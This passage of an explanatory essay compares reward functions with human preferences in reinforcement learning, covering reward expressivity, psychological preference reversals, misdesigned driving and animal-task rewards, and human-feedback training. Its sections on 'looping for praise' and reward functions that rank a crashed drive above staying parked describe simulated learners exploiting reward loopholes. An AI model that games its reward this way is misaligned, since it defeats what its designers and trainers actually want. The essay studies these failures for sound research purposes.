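The disagreement is about what people should compare. Suppose a driver takes a blind bend on the wrong side of the road and meets nobody. Pitis worries that when people compare runs, it isn't clear whether they should judge this one by what happened or by what could have happened. Comparing policies from a given starting situation avoids the problem, because chance hasn't yet determined the outcome. But annotators can't watch a policy the way they can watch a clip of a drive, and Pitis concedes that there is no obvious way for people to express preferences between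 policies.

### The two-napkin task

Abel and colleagues give a small task that no Markov reward can express. It has two situations and two actions, and a policy is acceptable if it takes a different action in each situation.

Suppose a robot lays one napkin at the near end of a table and then one at the far end. Each can be red or blue, and the host wants one of each colour. The state, the description of the situation that the reward can use, records only which end the robot is at. A Markov reward therefore consists of four numbers: a and b for red and blue at the near end, and c and d for red and blue at the far end, with any discount already included.

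| Napkins | Acceptable? | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Red, then blue | Yes | a + d |
| Blue, then red | Yes | b + c |
| Red, then red | No | a + c |
| Blue, then blue | No | b + d |

The returns of the two acceptable policies add up to a + b + c + d, and so do the returns of the two unacceptable ones. If both acceptable policies had higher returns than both unacceptable ones, the first total would be larger than the second, which is impossible.

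This task breaks the fifth axiom. After a red napkin the host wants a blue one, and after a blue napkin a red one, so changing the first napkin's color reverses the host's preference for the second.

Adding memory to the state allows the task to be written as a reward. If the state at the far end also records the colour of the first napkin, the reward can be 1 for a different colour and 0 for the same one. *Expressing Non-Markov Reward to a Markov Agent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) showed that a simple procedure for constructing states resolves the original example. An earlier paper, *Rewarding Behaviors*, describes an algorithm that determines what to add to the state when rewards are written as logical formulas about the past.

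If the robot has to remember everything, the number of possible histories grows quickly. With ten places and two colours, there are 512 by the time it reaches the last place. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward (Extended Abstract)*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues give this growth as one reason for concentrating on Markov rewards. But many tasks need much less memory. If the host only wants both colours to appear somewhere, the robot only needs to remember which colours it has used. A reward machine gives rewards based on a small, fixed memory like this. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that reward machines can produce some policy orderings that Markov rewards can't.

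Abel and colleagues tested random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, most with four situations and three actions, drawing 200 sets for each setting. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no matching reward function, and the share that had one fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. This shows that the problem isn't confined to contrived examples, but people don't choose their goals at random, so it is hard to say how often designers run into it.

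The researchers also found efficient algorithms that either construct a suitable reward function or determine that none exists. Whether one exists depends on the environment. A task can have a suitable reward function in each of two environments but no single reward function that works in both.

### Goals that memory can't fix

*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives the example of playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability. No Markov reward makes this the only optimal policy, and adding memory wouldn't help. The expected utility of a random mixture is the average of the utilities of its parts, so the mixture can't be better than its best part. Strictly preferring the mixture to each of its parts therefore violates the independence axiom.

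*Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) builds on Pitis's result but applies the axioms, including independence, only to randomness in the environment and not to the agent's own random choices. An entropy bonus, an extra reward for unpredictable behaviour, then follows from the axioms instead of violating them.

Limits on averages also break independence. Suppose a taxi company wants to save as much time as possible while using at most 5 kilowatt-hours per trip on average. A fast trip saves 10 minutes and uses 6 kilowatt-hours, a moderate trip saves 4 minutes and uses 4, and a crawl saves nothing and also uses 4. The company prefers moderate trips to fast ones because fast trips exceed the limit. But an even mix of fast trips and crawls saves 5 minutes on average and uses 5 kilowatt-hours, which meets the limit, while an even mix of moderate trips and crawls saves only 2 minutes. Mixing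 both options with crawls has reversed the preference. The company could instead subtract a penalty for each kilowatt-hour used, which may produce similar driving, but that is a different goal.

A preference for safety above everything else breaks continuity. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) study an outcome so bad that any chance of it, however small, is worse than any safe option, so there is no break-even point. Building on a 1954 theorem by Hausner, they show that two numbers are enough to represent this preference. The agent first compares the probability of staying safe under each option, and considers ordinary reward only when those probabilities are equal. The best policies keep many of the convenient properties they have with a single reward. Taken literally, though, an agent with this preference would give up any benefit to avoid a one-in-a-trillion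 risk, which few people would do.

Some goals concern what an agent could or would do, rather than what happens. For example, a designer might want a robot to always be able to return to its charger, even if it never needs to. Two robots can have identical histories even though only one of them could have returned. Abel and colleagues describe a related case in which the designer cares what a policy would do in a situation the agent never reaches. Bowling and colleagues exclude such goals by assuming that policies producing the same histories are equally good.

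*The Reward Hypothesis is False* bases its claim on three classes of task: those with several objectives, those that avoid risk, and "modal" ones, such as the charger example. The mathematics is largely undisputed. Bowling and colleagues treat such goals as failing one of the stated conditions, while the critics regard them as ordinary goals that the hypothesis should have covered. The critics have the better case against Sutton's wording, because he wrote "all" and the taxi company's limit is a sensible thing to want. But the exact conditions are more useful to an engineer than a true-or-false verdict, because they show what has to change before a reward will work.

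### Outcomes that nobody can rank

Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, object to completeness. They question how anyone could measure a walk on the beach and eating breakfast in the same units. Drawing on the philosopher Ruth Chang, they add that abstract values such as happiness and justice may not be comparable. If they are not, no single numerical scale can represent them, because any two numbers can be compared.

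Such cases can't be treated as ties. Suppose someone can't rank the walk against breakfast. Adding a free coffee makes breakfast slightly better, yet the person may still be unable to rank it against the walk. If both comparisons were ties, breakfast with coffee would have to be exactly as good as breakfast without it, but it is better.

A better reply is that comparisons depend on a purpose, which the designer of a task can supply. Chang notes that a stick can't simply be greater than a billiard ball, but it can be greater in length or mass. This reply is convincing for a robot that clears tables, but less so for a general assistant, because deciding how to weigh someone's happiness against fairness to others may be the hardest part of the job.

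Defenders of rewards can also point out that an agent that can't rank two options will still take one of them, so the designer might as well choose the numbers. This is a fair argument for using a reward in practice, but the numbers then rank the options in a way that nobody's preferences supported. The agent will apply that ranking consistently, including in cases the designer never considered.

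Bowling and colleagues defend a weaker claim than this. Their theorem covers only goals that satisfy the axioms, and they cite Robert Aumann's 1962 work on utility without completeness. *Three Dogmas* concedes that the hypothesis hardly deserves to be called a dogma, and recommends only that researchers know what assumptions they make when they use a reward and stay open to other ways of describing goals.

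### The more general notion, and its price

Preference is more general than reward. Any reward function, together with a rule for adding up rewards, produces a preference ordering, but many orderings don't come from any Markov reward. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) compare a reward to a sentence and a preference to its meaning. Two reward functions that produce the same ordering have the same meaning, as do "Rex chased the cat" and "the cat was chased by Rex". The preference alone doesn't determine the reward, because someone still has to choose how rewards combine over time.

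Preferences are more general than Markov rewards, which makes them much longer to write down. A task with ten steps and two actions at each has 1,024 possible runs, which gives 523,776 pairs to compare, not counting gambles. If the state records only the step number, a Markov reward for the same task needs 20 numbers.

It also makes planning harder. The standard method, dynamic programming, works backwards from the end, calculating how good each situation is from the situations that can follow it. This relies on splitting the value of a run into a reward now and a discounted value later. The fifth axiom guarantees that this split is possible, but an arbitrary ordering of runs doesn't allow it.

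There are compromises between Markov rewards and preference orderings. Abel and Ho list several ways of describing goals that Markov rewards can't express, including constraints, ranked priorities and temporal logic formulas. Many of these still allow some form of dynamic programming.

When preferences satisfy the five axioms, a few preferences are enough to recover the rest. Bowling and colleagues give an algorithm that considers only single steps and the same steps done twice. It sorts these short runs by preference and uses break-even gambles to measure how far apart they are. If a step is worth 4 when done once and 6 when done twice, its reward is 4 and its discount factor is 0.5, since 4 + 0.5 × 4 = 6. For the 20 steps in the example above, the algorithm sorts 40 short runs and the empty one, instead of 1,024 full runs.

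## Are preferences better defined than rewards?

In one sense, rewards are clearly better defined than preferences. A reward function always gives the same number for the same situation and action, while people's preferences, as Lambert points out, keep changing with experience. The argument for preferences is that there is a right answer about which run went better, even if there is no single right reward for a broken plate.

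The argument has three premises:

1. A comparison needs no unit, zero point or exchange rate.
2. A preference between outcomes needs no discount factor, no value for each step, and no horizon (a point after which consequences stop counting).
3. The person already has the preference and only has to report it.

If all three are true, a preference has a definite content before anyone makes an arbitrary choice, and a reward doesn't.

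### Exchange rates

When two options differ in only one respect, people can compare them without knowing the units. In a study from *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999), 294 students rated a fictional university applicant from 0 to 10. Each student saw one score from an unfamiliar exam. Among students who knew only that higher scores were better, the average rating was 5.1 for an applicant with 1,100 points and 5.8 for one with 1,400, a difference that could easily be chance. Among students who also knew that scores ran from 1,100 to 1,400, the averages were 3.0 and 8.3. A rating therefore depends on knowing the scale, but anyone who sees both scores can tell which is higher.

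Most pairs of answers differ in several respects. If one answer to a medical question is more accurate and the other is kinder, the annotator has to decide how much weight to give accuracy and kindness, even if nobody writes those weights down.

A comparison requires less information than a reward function, because it only requires knowing whether the exchange rate is above or below some threshold. Suppose two programmers both give 1 for each delivery, but one gives −5 for a breakage and the other −3. Both still rank the slow run from the first section (four deliveries, nothing broken) above the hasty one (six deliveries, one breakage).

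But if the hasty run delivers eight items, its return is 3 for one programmer and 5 for the other, against 4 for the slow run, and they disagree again. Easy comparisons don't depend on the exchange rate, so they reveal little about it. To learn how bad breakages are, a reward model needs comparisons between runs that are nearly tied, where the annotator's answer depends on the exchange rate that comparisons were supposed to avoid.

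### What happens after the clip

Someone who watches a robot clear a whole table can judge the run without choosing a discount factor or dividing the credit among the steps. Preferences that satisfy the axioms in the previous section imply a discount factor, but the person doesn't need to know it.

Short clips are harder to judge. Suppose the robot picks up two cups in one clip and leaves a plate hanging over the edge of the table. In another, it picks up one cup and pushes the plate back from the edge. If we count only what happens on screen, the first clip is better by one cup. But if the plate has a 50% chance of falling after the clip ends, and losing it is as bad as losing five cups, the first clip is worth 2 − 2.5 = −0.5 and the second is worth 1.

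An annotator who looks ahead also has to guess how the robot will behave next. A skilled robot would rescue the plate a second later, and a clumsy one might knock it off. Two annotators who want the same thing can therefore pick different clips. The standard method for fitting a reward model adds up the rewards within each clip, but annotators may be judging what they expect to happen afterwards.

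Even when people know the whole outcome, how they weigh its earlier parts against its later ones can depend on whether they see the options together or one at a time. Hsee and colleagues describe an experiment with two four-year salaries, one that fell over time but paid more in total and one that rose but paid less. People who saw both slightly preferred the higher-paying salary, while those who saw one at a time favoured the rising one.

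### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

The most direct evidence is against the premise that people have a preference before they are asked. Psychologists have found that people often construct one when asked, and that what they construct depends on the question.

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, gave 173 male students pairs of bets with about the same expected value. In one pair, the safe bet had a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The long shot had a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. The students chose which bet in each pair they would rather play. About an hour later, they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell each one.

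If both answers came from the same preference, each student should have put the higher price on the bet they chose. But 127 of the students put a higher price on the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet. Random mistakes would have produced reversals in both directions, yet 144 students never chose the long shot and then put a higher price on the safe bet. The students weren't indifferent either, since they reported equally strong preferences whether or not they later reversed them.

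Real money didn't remove the effect. In another experiment, 14 students answered each question three times, with reminders of their earlier answers, and then played the bets on a roulette wheel. Six reversed every time they had chosen the safe bet, and five sometimes did. Lichtenstein and Slovic's *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* reports reversals among casino patrons too.

People who give such answers can lose money. Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed a student who had chosen the safe bet all three times, but finally priced it at 400 points and the long shot at 550. Someone could sell him the long shot for 550 points, swap it for the safe bet he prefers, buy that back for 400, and repeat this cycle, called a money pump, gaining 150 points each time. Of the 11 students interviewed after the roulette experiment, six changed at least one answer after a little persuasion,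 and three did so only after hearing about the money pump. The other two refused, insisting that both answers reflected their true feelings.

One defense of comparisons is that the prices were distorted. The 173 students priced the long shots $3.56 above their expected value on average, but the safe bets 7 cents below theirs. Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation is that people start from the amount they could win and don't reduce it enough for the odds. People choosing between two bets have no such starting point, so their choices may be closer to what they want.

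That is a reasonable defence, but choices may be distorted too. In an experiment with 49 pairs of bets, the difference in possible losses strongly predicted which bet students chose, but had no such effect on the prices they put on the bets. The ratio of possible winnings affected prices but not choices. Choosing and pricing seem to have directed students' attention to different features of the same bets.

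### Seeing one option or two

Preferences can also reverse when the question stays the same but people see the options separately instead of together. In *The Evaluability Hypothesis* (Hsee, 1996), students said what salary they would offer a programmer. One candidate had written 70 programs in a specialised language and had a grade average of 3.0 out of 5. The other had written only 10 but had an average of 4.9. Some students saw both candidates, and others saw only one.

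| Option | Average offer when shown together | Average offer when shown alone |
|---|---|---|
| Programmer with 70 programs, lower grades | $33,200 | $26,800 |
| Programmer with 10 programs, higher grades | $31,200 | $32,700 |
| CD player with better sound, holding 5 discs | $228 | $212 |
| CD player with worse sound, holding 20 discs | $204 | $256 |

Hsee's explanation is that some qualities are hard to judge without a comparison. The students knew what a good grade was but not whether 70 programs was a lot, so they gave experience little weight until they saw a candidate with only 10.

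Seeing both options sometimes corrects an obvious mistake. Hsee (1998) found that, when people each saw only one set of dishes, those shown 24 intact pieces valued them more highly than others valued a set with the same 24, seven more intact pieces and a few broken ones. People who saw both sets preferred the larger one.

In other cases, it isn't clear which answer is the mistake. Hsee and colleagues describe a study of a dispute with a neighbour. One settlement gave the participant $600 and the neighbour $800, while the other gave each of them $500. When participants compared the settlements side by side, 75% found the $600 one more acceptable. When they rated the settlements one at a time, 71% gave the equal split the higher rating. People notice the extra $100 when they compare the settlements and the unfairness when they see the unequal one alone, and a sensible person could care about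 either.

A chatbot annotator usually sees two responses, but a user usually sees only one. The annotator may therefore choose a response for a quality that the user would hardly notice.

### Preferences that go round in a circle

Side-by-side choices can also contradict one another. *Intransitivity of Preferences* (Tversky, 1969) used five gambles, a to e. Gamble a had a 7 in 24 chance of winning $5.00. Each later gamble raised the chance by 1 in 24 and cut the prize by 25 cents, so e had an 11 in 24 chance of winning $4.00. Each gamble's card showed the prize as a number and the chance as part of a disc, which made small differences in probability hard to judge.

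Tversky tested 18 Harvard students and selected eight who seemed likely to produce cycles. These eight chose between every pair of gambles 20 times over five weeks. One student chose a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, but chose a over e only 15% of the time. Six of the eight had cycles in their majority choices, and chance was an unlikely explanation for five of them. Because Tversky selected the students and designed the gambles to produce cycles, the experiment shows that cycles can happen but not how common they are.

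One student explained that he took the higher prize when the chances were close and the better chance when they weren't. An annotator could easily follow a similar rule, choosing the more accurate answer unless the two are within 5 points, and otherwise the kinder one. Suppose three answers have these scores:

| Answer | Accuracy | Kindness |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 90 |
| B | 64 | 70 |
| C | 68 | 50 |

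The annotator prefers A to B and B to C because the two answers in each pair have similar accuracy scores and the first is kinder. But C is 8 points more accurate than A, so the annotator prefers C to A.

Tversky argued that people compare options one quality at a time because it is easier. Comparing two candidates' intelligence is simpler than working out how one candidate's intelligence and emotional stability combine. One such method is to weigh the difference on each quality separately and add up the results. Tversky proved that, with three or more qualities, this method is certain to avoid cycles only if each difference counts in proportion to its size. But then it is equivalent to scoring each option on every quality and adding up the scores, which again means fixed exchange rates between qualities.

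Researchers still disagree about whether the cycles in these experiments are real. In *Transitivity of Preferences*, Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober describe an adviser who teaches in a different building on each of three days and always picks the meeting place nearest her classroom. Over time, she chooses the alumni center over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni center, each two-thirds of the time. Her overall choices form a cycle even though her ranking is consistent on any given day. They reconsidered Tversky's data and more than 20 other studies, and found that much of the evidence fits consistent rankings that change over time.

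Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (*Intransitivity and Transitivity of Preferences*, 2020) reanalysed Tversky's gambling experiment and its replications, and found that many individuals' majority choices did cycle in predictable ways. Regenwetter and colleagues reject this test because the adviser would fail it too. Butler and Pogrebna (*Predictably intransitive preferences*, 2018) designed new lotteries and found that cycles could be the most common pattern even after they considered explanations based on random variation. Some people probably do have cyclic preferences over options designed to produce them. But the alternative explanation, that a person's ranking varies from day to day, also weakens the idea that a person has one preference to report, since the adviser has three rankings and a single choice reflects only that day's.

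### Should preferences be the target at all?

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that preferences are the wrong thing to aim for. It holds that people construct preferences from values and reasons, such as a wish to be honest or a judgment that a film is artistic. A preference records only that one option is better, without the reasons that would show how the judgment applies in other cases.

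Like Abel and colleagues, they question whether all values fit on one scale or whether some are incommensurable. Their example is choosing between staying in a democratic country at severe risk of poverty and moving to one with material security but no political freedom. An annotator who can't rank two options but has to pick one will produce a label that looks like any other, even though it doesn't reflect a preference.

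They accept rewards for some purposes. When people buy groceries, plan a trip or do maths homework, they are usually willing to trade one value against another, so a single number can represent what they want. The objection is to treating such judgments as a person's preferences about everything.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose instead to align an AI system with standards for its role, which the people affected should negotiate and agree on. For a general assistant, these standards include respecting the user's values, leaving hard choices to the user and refusing to harm others. They think RLHF already works partly in this way, because annotators usually judge whether an answer is helpful or truthful rather than whether they personally like it. Preferences then serve as evidence about the standard rather than as the goal of alignment.

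One defense of preferences is that gaps and cycles are irrational because they expose people to money pumps. Someone who can't rank the walk on the beach against breakfast, with or without the free coffee, might swap breakfast with coffee for the walk, then the walk for plain breakfast, and end up worse off. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues answer with Elliott Thornley's argument that a person can avoid this by never accepting anything worse than an option they have already turned down. In this example, they would refuse plain breakfast because they had already given up breakfast with coffee. This argument defends gaps, but not cycles.

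Another reply is to aim for the preferences people would have if they were better informed and had thought longer. This would resolve some of the reversals above, since most of the students interviewed about their bets changed at least one answer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept it as a partial solution, but they object that people also change what they value without becoming better informed, for example by taking up an art or adapting to oppressive conditions. The earlier and later preferences may then be equally well informed.

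The case against treating preferences as basic is convincing, but even with standards for a role, someone still has to weigh values against each other. A good assistant is both honest and kind, for example, and honesty and kindness can conflict in a single reply. Comparing possible replies is a natural way to decide which matters more.

### What "better" means to an annotator

"Which is better?" can mean several things when it is asked without instructions. For example, one poem about a goldfish may be better for a small child and another for a poetry magazine.

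Two annotators can therefore disagree because they have answered different questions, and one person can answer the two questions differently. In an example from Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, most users say they would enjoy a language model that can write copyrighted short stories. If asked whether a model should do this, all things considered, some of the same users might say no because of the authors' rights. Both answers are real preferences, and an annotator's click doesn't show which one it records.

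Guidelines can settle much of this. They can specify whether to judge for the user or for everyone affected, which qualities count, and whether to judge a clip by what it shows or by what is likely to follow. They can also give annotators background information they lack. In the CD player experiment, some students learned the usual range of sound distortion on the market, and the reversal disappeared. Students who saw only one player offered $222 for the one with better sound and $177 for the other, close to the $222 and $186 offered by those who saw both.

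A comparison made under such guidelines can be quite well defined, but much of the definition comes from the people who wrote the guidelines. They face the same decisions as someone designing a reward function, and can leave those decisions unmade if they use vague wording. The rule "Choose the more accurate answer, or the kinder one if they are about equally accurate" produced the cycle among answers A, B and C, even though it sounds clear.

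The guideline could avoid the cycle by fixing how many points of kindness one point of accuracy is worth. Moving from A to B, or from B to C, gains 4 points of accuracy and loses 20 of kindness, so the break-even rate is 5. Below that rate A is the best answer, and above it C is. To rank these three answers, whoever writes the guideline only has to decide whether the rate is above or below 5.

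## What goes wrong when people write or hand out rewards

Someone writing a reward function has to choose a specific number for an exchange rate, while someone writing an annotation guideline can sometimes just decide whether the rate is above or below 5. Even trained people are bad at choosing the number, and the learning algorithm then adds it up over hundreds of steps.

### Thirty experts and a thirsty animal

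For *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues recruited 30 people with a background in reinforcement learning, most of them PhD students. Each spent an hour on a version of the task in which the simulated animal has to drink before it can eat. The animal lives for 200 steps and scores a point for each step on which it is fed. Participants chose a reward for each combination of hunger and thirst, plus a learning algorithm and its settings. They could train several agents and submit the best. The first 12 participants struggled on a 6 × 6 grid, so the researchers gave the other 18 a 4 × 4 grid.

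Participants could simply have given a reward of 1 for being fed and 0 for being hungry, and any of the available algorithms could have learned from it. Yet 97% of them added hints to the reward, and 53% submitted a reward function whose best policy fails the task for some positions of the food and water. When food and water were in neighbouring corners, 83% of the functions worked, compared with only 47% when they were in opposite corners.

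The main cause was that 83% of participants graded each state by how good it was relative to the others. One participant reasoned that being fed and not thirsty is best, being hungry and thirsty is worst, and quenching thirst matters more than eating. That participant assigned rewards of 1.0 for fed and not thirsty, 0.3 for hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 for fed but thirsty, and −1.0 for hungry and thirsty.

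That looks reasonable as a ranking of moments. But under these rewards, the best policy is to stand at the water and drink forever. Suppose the food is nine steps away, the longest distance on the small grid, and the animal makes a lucky trip on which it gets thirsty only after ten steps of eating:

| Part of the trip | Steps | Reward per step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk to the food | 9 | 0.3 | 2.7 |
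| Eat, not thirsty | 9 | 1.0 | 9.0 |
| Eat, now thirsty | 1 | −0.35 | −0.35 |
| Walk back, hungry and thirsty | 9 | −1.0 | −9.0 |
| Drink | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| **Whole trip** | **29** | | **2.65** |
| **Stay at the water instead** | **29** | **0.3** | **8.7** |

Most trips go worse than this, because the animal has only a 39% chance (0.9⁹) of reaching the food before it gets thirsty.

Only 30% of the participants mentioned that rewards accumulate. One of them warned that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty would keep the animal at the water. That participant's reward function still gave 0.5 for this state, and it failed in the opposite-corners case for that reason.

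The other common problem was overfitting, which here means tailoring a reward function to one algorithm or group of settings so that it works badly with others. Booth and colleagues looked for it among the 22 participants who had tried several functions and submitted one that worked at least in the easy case. Fifteen of them (68%) had abandoned a function that did much better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. One participant abandoned a function that kept the animal fed for 138,092 steps during training with one of these algorithms, and submitted one that kept it fed for 1,031.

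In a separate experiment, the researchers ranked 5,196 reward functions by how well agents learned from them. Changing the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 produced an almost unrelated ranking, with a correlation of 0.07.

This is one toy task, and an hour isn't long. But real tasks need many more than four numbers, and people choose those numbers in much the same way. Booth and colleagues surveyed 24 practitioners and found that 92% had used trial and error to refine their most recent reward function.

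### Published rewards that prefer a crash

A reward function implies preferences, so it can be tested by working out what they are. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, did this for reward functions from published research on self-driving cars. They compared a drive that goes well until the car crashes halfway with one in which the car stays parked. The comparison was possible for nine of the reward functions they studied closely, and seven of those ranked the drive that crashed above staying parked.

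One of the seven came with CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. It gives 1 for each metre of progress and 0.05 for each km/h of speed gained. It takes away 2 if the car ends up completely in the other lane, and 0.00002 if the collision destroys the car. On a 1 km route, a car that reaches 60 km/h, swerves out of its lane and crashes halfway has a return of

500 + 3 − 2 − 0.00002 ≈ 501.

The parked car gets 0. At these weights, wrecking the car costs as much as losing 0.02 millimetres of progress.

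Finishing the route earns 1,003, so a car that can finish safely will do so. The misordering matters when the car can't be sure of finishing, for example in thick fog, and should stay where it is. It matters less for one of the other functions, which was written for a racing game, where a crash hurts nobody.

A bigger penalty for crashing can make parking score higher than a crashed drive and still leave the car willing to take large risks. Subtracting an extra 1,000 for a crash makes the crashed drive worth −499, so parking is better. But if the car has probability p of finishing, setting off is worth 1,003p − 499(1 − p), which is above zero whenever p is more than about 0.33. The car would therefore still set off if it expected two crashes for every completed trip. For it to set off only when it expected at least 100,000 km between crashes, the penalty would have to be about 100 million.

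By this test, all nine functions rewarded driving that was too reckless. One that had passed the first test gives −10 for a collision, 1 for getting across an intersection and a small penalty for delay. Under that function, pulling out is the better choice as long as the car gets across about five times for every crash. Knox and colleagues estimated that none of the nine requires a car to drive more safely than a drunk 16- or 17-year-old American driver.

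In practice, though, a very large penalty will make a car that is just beginning to learn stay parked. The car can't yet drive safely, so staying parked is the correct choice, but it then learns nothing more. The researchers suggest starting with a competent policy, or raising the penalty gradually to its true value as the car improves.

Presumably nobody involved preferred crashing to parking. All eight teams that described their methods had adjusted their reward functions until the trained car drove acceptably. This tests how the car behaves when trained with one algorithm, but it doesn't show how the reward function ranks other behaviour.

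A reward that seems sensible can still imply an odd preference. If the reward is the share of the route completed, a taxi service that always drops its passengers halfway averages 0.5, and so does one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before they start. Knox and colleagues would much rather use the second service.

### A number for a death

Rewards are hardest to set for outcomes that seem to have no numerical value. Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2012), in *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, discuss a simulated cancer treatment in which the reward function has to cover tumour size, the drugs' side effects and the possibility that the patient dies. The simulation's designers had assigned death a reward of −60.

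If death were worth −60 and a cure 15, four cures would make up for one death, and a drug that cured 80% of patients and killed 20% would be exactly as good as one that did nothing. With death at −600, it would take 40 cures to make up for one death. Neither value for death is obviously right, and most doctors would be reluctant to defend either.

A doctor can rank survival above death without assigning either a number, which makes comparisons attractive in medicine. But a treatment's outcome is uncertain, so that ranking alone can't settle whether to give it. The decision also depends on how much risk of a bad outcome is acceptable for a chance at a better one.

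Governments already put a monetary value on saving a life. Knox and colleagues note that the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. Economists usually derive such values from how much people will pay, or give up in wages, for a small reduction in their risk of dying. The resulting number is cardinal, but it comes from people's choices between risks and money. Probably the best argument for preferences in this example is that, although a number is still needed, the right kind of comparison can supply one that reflects somebody's actual values.

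### Rewards from a person who is watching

Instead of writing a reward function in advance, a person can watch the system learn and hand out rewards along the way, as a dog trainer does. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) presents a framework for this called TAMER. The trainer signals approval or disapproval, for example by pressing a button, and the software turns each signal into a number. A model learns to predict that number for each action in each situation, and the agent takes the action with the highest prediction. The software ignores silence, because the trainer may have stopped paying attention.

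TAMER doesn't add up future rewards because, Knox and Stone argue, the trainer has already considered an action's later effects. Someone who approves of a robot moving a glass out of the way approves of both the movement and what it makes possible. In two test tasks, people without technical training taught agents a good policy faster than standard reinforcement learning algorithms found one.

The method works best if a trainer's number depends only on the action and the situation. Knox and Stone suspected it doesn't, because trainers expect more as the agent improves. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, tested this with online participants who trained a virtual dog to take the shortest route to a goal without crossing certain squares. After each step, participants gave feedback on a scale from −50 (a mild electric shock) to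 50 (treats).

The researchers had scripted the dog's behaviour. In the first two rounds, some people saw a bad dog that walked straight through the forbidden squares, others an alright dog that took a detour, and others a good dog. In the third round every dog took the detour, and its first step was the same for everyone. People who had seen the bad dog gave that step an average reward of 9.8, while those who had seen the alright dog gave it −18.3 and those who had seen the good dog gave it −10.8.

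No reward function r(s, a) can produce these numbers, because the situation and the action were the same each time. MacGlashan and colleagues propose that people judge how much better or worse an action is than what the learner usually does, a quantity called the advantage. Suppose three routes are worth 2, 5 and 9. A dog that usually takes the worst route gets 5 − 2 = 3 for trying the middle one. Once it has learned to take the best route, it gets 5 − 9 = −4 for the middle one. When it takes the best route every time, it gets 9 − 9 = 0, so praise fades as the dog learns.

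If so, the trainer's number is already a comparison between this action and the dog's usual behaviour. A learner that treats the number as a fixed score for the action can unlearn what it was taught, as a TAMER agent did in a case MacGlashan and colleagues describe. Their own algorithm, COACH, treats feedback as an advantage, and they used it to teach a small wheeled robot five behaviours.

### Looping for praise

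A learner that does add up the praise can also go wrong, because it can collect praise repeatedly for the same progress, as the robot could with its bonus for half-clearing the table.

Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019), in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, describe the same problem with a dog, Fido, whose owner wants him to follow a path to the house and stay out of the flowerbeds. Suppose the owner gives 0.5 for each step forward along the path, 1 for entering the house and nothing for a step back. If the house is four steps away, going straight in earns 3 × 0.5 + 1 = 2.5. If Fido instead walks to the last tile before the house and paces back and forth, he has earned 3.0 after nine steps in total and can keep earning more.

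The owner could prevent this by scolding each step back more than she praises each step forward. To test whether people do this, Ho and colleagues asked 39 participants to reward or punish single steps by 24 dogs, and also asked which mixtures of treats and punishments a dog would find worthwhile overall. Judging by those answers, 36 of the 39 had created at least one loop that a dog would find worth repeating.

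People seemed to use rewards as messages. Some marked each step as right or wrong. Another large group praised any step onto the path, even away from the house, and punished any step into the garden. An observant learner can infer something about what the trainer wants from either pattern, but a learner that only collects treats can exploit both. The wording of the scale made little difference, as loops were about equally common whether the scale used shocks and biscuits or only scolding and praise.

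In another experiment, trainers didn't cut back on praise when a dog exploited it. The experiment had 180 people train learners that responded to their feedback. Some learners maximised total reward, while others treated each signal as a clue to which action the trainer wanted. Everyone could teach the dog to stay on the path, but only the learners that treated feedback as clues reliably learned to go inside. A simulated trainer that rewarded only arrival and punished mistakes could teach every type of learner, so the task itself wasn't too hard.

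Knox and Stone, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, call such loops "positive circuits" and trace them to people's bias towards giving positive reward. TAMER avoids Fido's loop because it considers only the next reward, and at the last tile entering the house earns 1 while stepping back earns nothing. It does less well if the trainer praises steps onto the path in either direction, because on the earlier tiles a step forward then earns no more than a step back.

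These results apply to rewards for single steps. When someone rates a finished answer with one number, there is no loop of rewarded steps to exploit.

### Better tools

Many of these mistakes are easy to find once someone looks, which suggests that better tools would help. The crash test needs only two imagined drives and some arithmetic, and Knox and colleagues point out that it works equally well on a reward function learned from comparisons. Booth and colleagues, like Knox, recommend writing the goal and the hints as separate functions. Inverse reward design instead treats a written reward function only as evidence of what its designer wanted.

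Muslimani and colleagues (2025) tested a tool of this kind with 11 practitioners, using their score for how well a reward function agrees with a person's ranking. Practitioners were 41% more successful at choosing reward functions that trained good policies when they had access to the score. The result is encouraging, though the study was small.

Language models can also draft the reward function. In *Eureka* (2023), Ma, Liang and colleagues gave GPT-4 a simulator's code and a description of the task. GPT-4 wrote several reward functions, the software trained a policy on each, and GPT-4 used the results to improve them. The final versions beat rewards written by human experts on 83% of 29 tasks. Li, Hao and colleagues (2025) improved on this with R*, in which a language model writes the structure of the reward function and several programs that judge which of two clips is better. The system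 adjusts the reward function's weights to fit the pairs on which these programs agree. On a range of robot tasks, its rewards outperformed both earlier automated methods and human designs.

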